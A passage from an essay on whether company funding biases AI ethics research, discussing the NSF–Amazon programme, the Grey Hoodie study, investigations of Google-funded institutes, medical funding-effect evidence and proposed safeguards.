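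NSF replied by email that the collaboration protected the integrity of the research because Amazon had no role in selection, the results would be open to everyone, and Amazon's researchers could be involved only if the grantee asked or agreed. The last point was accurate for advice and internships, but NSF did not mention the reports, meetings and site reviews that Amazon could require.

NSF also argued that partnerships bring "pressing, real-world" problems from industry to university researchers. Benkler worried that companies would influence which problems academics study, and NSF was presenting a form of that influence as a benefit. It can be a benefit, because researchers who know how companies use AI may ask better questions. But neither call obliged Amazon to share any data, and by 2021 Amazon had reduced its offer of software and computing to directing grantees to what was already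 public. The rules therefore did not secure the access that NSF had given as a reason for the partnership.

The wording of the calls gives Benkler's argument some support. Both described the goal as AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and required a lead researcher with expertise in computer science and a project with "computational innovation". A proposal to study whether the police should use face recognition at all would have had difficulty meeting these requirements. Even the Brookings article, which defends the programme, remarks on the language about acceptance and notes that large technology companies would benefit enormously from greater public trust in AI. But NSF's computer science directorate may well have wanted technical projects even without Amazon, and the calls don't show who wrote which passage.

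Margetta also said that NSF had checked that the programme gave Amazon no competitive advantage. This is not quite right. If a university patented an invention from a funded project, Amazon could use it for free, while Google might have to pay. But grantees had to publish their results and release their code, so the advantage was probably small.

### The end of the programme and the 2025 cancellations

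The 2022 awards were the last. Todd Leen, one of the programme's directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away from these important research issues" and that its general computer science programmes would take them over. NSF has since archived the programme's page.

In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants to comply with the Trump administration's orders against research on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on misinformation. By 21 May it had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). Most awards from the programme's first two rounds had probably ended by then, but three-year awards from 2022 could still have been active.

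NSF probably cut short at least one of the grants. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported that the April cancellations included a computer scientist's study of how AI could reduce bias in medical information. The newspaper did not name the grant, but the description fits BRIMI ("Bias Reduction In Medical Information"), a 2022 award to Shiri Dori-Hacohen at the University of Connecticut. Dori-Hacohen's *BRIMI* describes plans for a Twitter bot to flag biased or false medical claims, so the orders on misinformation would also have covered the project. Because Amazon paid its share under a separate agreement, a cancellation by NSF would not automatically have ended the company's support.

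NSF may have cancelled other awards from the programme too. Grant Witness, a group that tracks disrupted research grants, counts 85 terminated grants in the computer science directorate in its *NSF Summary*. When the group published *New NSF terminations* in May 2026, NSF had not updated its own public list since June 2025, so the list would be missing any later cancellations.

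## Does company money bias AI ethics research, and which safeguards help?

The Munich agreement and the NSF rules mostly limited what a company could demand. But money can influence research in at least four ways even when the company demands nothing, and each would leave different evidence.

A company can fund academics who already agree with it, without trying to change what they write. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe a case from cardiology. Drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money often made these scientists prominent. To detect this influence, one would have to compare the scientists' earlier work with that of similar academics who never got a grant. Comparing their own papers before and after the grants would reveal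 nothing, because they hadn't changed their minds. Google seems to have tried something like this with Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Fortune (2017) reported that Crane declined Google's money for a paper arguing against antitrust regulation of search engines, saying that such money gets "in the way of objective academic research". The paper would presumably have made the same argument if he had accepted.

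A funder can also steer researchers towards some topics and away from others. Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. The results may well be right, but they draw attention away from sugar. Detecting steering would mean comparing the topics of funded and unfunded work, and ideally reading the proposals that the funder rejected.

Researchers may soften their criticism because they fear losing the next grant. If so, it should become milder as renewal approaches and sharper after the money ends. The best-known example comes from a think tank rather than a university. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and the Schmidt family's foundation. Benton's *Google Critic Ousted From New America* recounts that the think tank pushed out a scholar in 2017, not long after he had praised a $2.7 billion European fine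 against Google. New America denied that this was the reason. Even if it was, New America could have acted without a request from Google.

Finally, a company can use a university's reputation to gain credibility, even if the research is flawless. Evidence of this would appear in what the company tells courts, legislators and the public. A Google strategy, leaked in 2020, for lobbying on the EU's Digital Markets Act made working with favourable academics a key aim, according to Clarke and colleagues.

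### The Grey Hoodie study

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the source of the most quoted number in this debate. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist in Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, at Harvard Medical School, used websites and CVs to check whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They recorded professors who had published too little information as "unknown". They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

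Forty-nine professors met that test. Nineteen had received company money, 14 had not, and the funding of the other 16 was unknown. The well-known 58% figure is 19 out of 33, which leaves out the unknowns. The share of all 49 who had received company money could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. It is probably below 58%, because one award listed on a website was enough to count a professor as company-funded, while ruling out company funding required a fairly complete CV.

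The brothers also counted internships, consulting and company-funded doctorates, which brought the figure to 32 out of 33. That category is broad enough to include a summer job from twenty years ago.

Among all professors working on AI at the four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58%) had received company money. Companies therefore don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers, who received it about as often as their colleagues. But the conflict of interest is more serious for ethics researchers because they assess the industry's conduct.

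Abdalla and Abdalla overstate their result when they write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". The figure counts faculty who had received such money at any point in their careers. More importantly, the study did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so it does not show whether the money affected their research.

The rest of their argument compares company funding of AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's funding of science. In 1954, as the public learned of the link between smoking and lung cancer, cigarette companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million on independent scientists. The people who approved the grants, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked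 for projects that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

The brothers argue that technology companies responded to bad publicity in a similar way, by funding ethics research, sponsoring conferences and cultivating receptive academics. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company.

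The Abdalla brothers concede that the four elite universities they studied don't represent academia as a whole, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harm is harder to trace than a smoker's death. No lawsuit has opened the companies' files, so the brothers do not claim that the companies intend to distort research. They also admit to choosing tobacco as a comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction". That choice hurt the paper's reception. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, that feedback was sharply split and that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

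The comparison with tobacco works fairly well for borrowed reputation, which is visible from outside, but is much weaker for control of research. The case against tobacco rests on documents showing that lawyers vetoed projects. The nearest equivalent the brothers cite is a set of leaked instructions for Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone", which applied to the company's own employees, not to academics with grants.

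### Investigations by journalists and campaigners

Clarke and colleagues reported in the New Statesman that six leading institutes in the EU had taken tens of millions of pounds from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft over five years. Besides the Munich institute, they discussed Berlin's HIIG, which had accepted almost €14 million from Google. By the time of the article, Google provided a third of HIIG's third-party funding. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Google had provided close to three-quarters of the total in 2017, and few of HIIG's scholars mentioned its support in their papers.

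The clearest failure to disclose funding was at the Brussels Privacy Hub, a mainly Google-funded centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The university confirmed that Google gave at least €50,000 a year towards the chair held by Christopher Kuner, the hub's co-director, but neither Kuner's profile nor the chair's web page mentioned this. Kuner replied that Google had not established the chair, that the hub had several funders and disclosed them on its governance page, and that nobody had ever accused it of supporting the industry's agenda. The university promised to publish more information.

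A network of economists based at UCLouvain in Belgium would not reveal how much Google had given it. Its founder, Emilio Calvano, said that Google did not interfere in the research or influence who got the money. But Neil Gandal, who helps manage the network, said that Google wanted members to work on things that were "relevant" and sometimes sent them policy debates to consider, such as the one over the Digital Markets Act. His account is good evidence that Google tried to steer topics, because it comes from a recipient who was defending the arrangement. It doesn't show whether anyone took up the suggestions, or what they concluded.

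Researchers at the institutes said they felt no pressure to go easy on their funders. One anonymous academic thought this missed the point, because companies were trying to amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with".

Critics of company funding can also have backers with their own interests. The Tech Transparency Project belongs to the Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit. Oracle, a software company then fighting Google in court over intellectual property, confirmed that it was one of the backers of the Campaign's Google project (Roberts, 2016, *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*). The Campaign refused to name its other donors. When the Campaign published a list of Google-funded academic papers in 2017, Google called the list "highly misleading" and pointed to Oracle's funding in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*.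 The Campaign for Accountability (2017) replied that Google always blames someone else when its own conduct is exposed.

Google was right about some of the counting. The Tech Transparency Project's list included papers by people whose employer or co-author had received Google's money, and by people who had held a small Google fellowship years earlier. Within days, the project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* removed two papers by an unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre from the list and admitted that the project had wrongly accused two other authors of failing to disclose funding. But the academics were able to find these mistakes because the project had published its data. And as Abdalla and Abdalla point out, Google was dismissing research because of who had paid for it, even though it didn't want readers to distrust Google-funded research for the same reason.

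### The funding effect in medicine

Medical researchers have measured whether sponsored studies reach different results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pools papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). By the first figure, if 50 of every 100 other trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

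The usual signs of a badly run trial could not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Peer reviewers who checked only the standard points of method would have missed this bias. This matters for AI ethics because people often suggest that peer review will catch any bias.

The figure from drug trials may not apply to ethics research. A drug trial usually tests the sponsor's own product, while an ethics paper may never mention the funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* adds that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. Ethics papers are too varied for that. Their conclusions are also harder to classify: two careful readers could disagree about whether a philosopher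 who recommends audits of face recognition instead of a ban has favoured Amazon. The effect in ethics could be smaller because the funder's product is less often at stake, or larger because no trial protocol constrains an ethicist's judgement.

### Studies of AI and technology research from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies have measured company involvement in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry had funded about 10% of those from 2018 to 2022. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of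 those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite each other. Companies may be good at picking strong researchers, but either way the work they fund gets more attention.

The study closest to a test of bias is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues. They searched public records on 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, though only 20% disclosed any. They then sorted the papers into five topics by the sources each paper cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

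That is what one would expect if companies preferred research that blames users. But the study could not determine whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose people whose priorities already suited them. A tenth of the researchers accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration, which fits the second explanation. The study did not test whether papers on the same topic reached different findings.

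*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how companies' own AI safety research similarly favours alignment and pre-release testing over problems that arise in use, such as bias. But those are employees' choices, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of grants to universities.

In-kind support may also affect which tools researchers use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers whose authors acknowledged cloud or software credits from companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and inspect. A plausible reason is that researchers can spend credits only on the vendor's own platform. The result is fragile, since the gap halved after adjusting for model size, and in the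 subset of papers with full country data it was 1.1 points and not statistically significant.

There are individual examples of possible bias in findings. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss an experiment on the 2020 US election that academics ran with Meta. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. This result would ordinarily be statistically significant (p = 0.015), but it was not after a correction for testing many outcomes. Meta had earlier used a much looser threshold in a study of its platform's benefits for wellbeing. The correction was good practice, and I would not call it bias on its own, but the comparison shows how a defensible choice of method can determine a study's main finding.

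### The case for company money

Defenders argue that much of this research would not otherwise happen. Google says its grants add to public and university funding rather than replace it. Victoria Nash, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, told Clarke and colleagues that the British government prefers universities to have a range of funders. Gandal argued that the UCLouvain grants, worth €8,000 in 2019–20 and €16,000 the following year, top up low academic salaries and so give economists less reason to take consulting work, which could tie them more closely to a company.

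Access may be the better argument for collaborating with companies. Even Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete firewall between academia and industry because collaboration gives academics data they could not get elsewhere and helps their findings reach products.

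Defenders also point to recipients who criticise their funders. Nash said that many of the Oxford institute's staff and students were among the strongest critics of technology firms. Google named three academics on the Campaign's list who had opposed it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. These cases are evidence against the idea that academics who take a company's money stop criticising it. They are weaker evidence against selection or steering, because Google picked its three critics from a long list and they don't show how the typical recipient behaves. It would help to know how often companies renew their critics' grants.

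### What each safeguard would block

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it does not change researchers' incentives. It helps readers discount a paper and makes it harder for companies to borrow a university's reputation unnoticed. At present it works badly. The main professional body for language-processing research does not require authors to state conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple checkbox. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose company affiliations for five of its seventeen authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 42% of the social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests. For disclosure to mean much, journals would have to check declarations and punish false ones.

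Publishing contracts would let outsiders see how easily a funder could retaliate. TUM could hardly have called Facebook's gift unconditional if anyone could have read the gift letter. Publication might deter a few donors but has little other downside. It would not address how companies choose whom to fund.

If a company commits all the money in advance, researchers need not worry about losing it halfway through, though they may still want another grant afterwards. The company also gives up the power to stop paying for poor work, so it would probably commit less money and choose recipients more carefully.

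Pooled funds weaken the link between a grantee and any single company. Mohamed Abdalla proposed to Williams that a central body should manage industry money for elite universities. No company could then punish a critic on its own, but companies that share an interest in light regulation could still steer the whole pool away from research that supports stricter rules. Adding money from outside the industry might help more. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides suggestive evidence from medicine. It found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those with mixed funding, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Abdalla was not optimistic that a central body would be created, and he expected the many senior computer scientists with close industry ties to resist it.

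Having someone else select the researchers, as NSF did, directly prevents a company from choosing sympathetic ones. Mathematicians now face the same problem. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) reports that an advisory group warned in October against companies designating the researchers who interpret AI-generated results. OpenAI has since contributed to the Simons Foundation for independently administered work on such results. Outside selection gives incomplete protection if the company helps write the call for proposals or, like Google at UCLouvain, sends in suggestions. It also takes longer than a direct grant.

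Yochai Benkler proposes that governments fund the research and compel companies to share data. This would block all four forms of company influence, because the company would not choose the researchers, fund their work or get credit for it. The EU's Digital Services Act partly does this by requiring large online platforms to give researchers access to data, though legislators did not write it with AI developers in mind. Researchers must also be able to check the data they receive. In an earlier voluntary scheme, Facebook's data arrived almost two years late, and researchers had written several papers before anyone discovered that it omitted nearly half of the users with identified political preferences.

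Compelled access also puts users' privacy at risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure "clean rooms", where researchers can analyse data but not copy it, and independent boards to decide who gets in. The larger drawback is the need for public money, which makes researchers dependent on governments. Governments also have interests in what researchers find, and the NSF cancellations of 2025 show that a public funder can end grants for political reasons.

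Abdalla and Abdalla would separate AI ethics from computer science departments and give it a stricter code, while letting computer scientists keep taking company money for technical work. This addresses a pressure that the other safeguards miss, because an ethicist with no company grant may still hesitate to offend a firm that funds another laboratory in the department. But company money also reaches other fields (Kuner is a lawyer, and the UCLouvain network consists of economists), so a new department would not keep it out unless its code banned it. The ethicists would also lose daily contact with colleagues who understand AI systems and, unless governments compelled access, perhaps their best chance of examining those systems.
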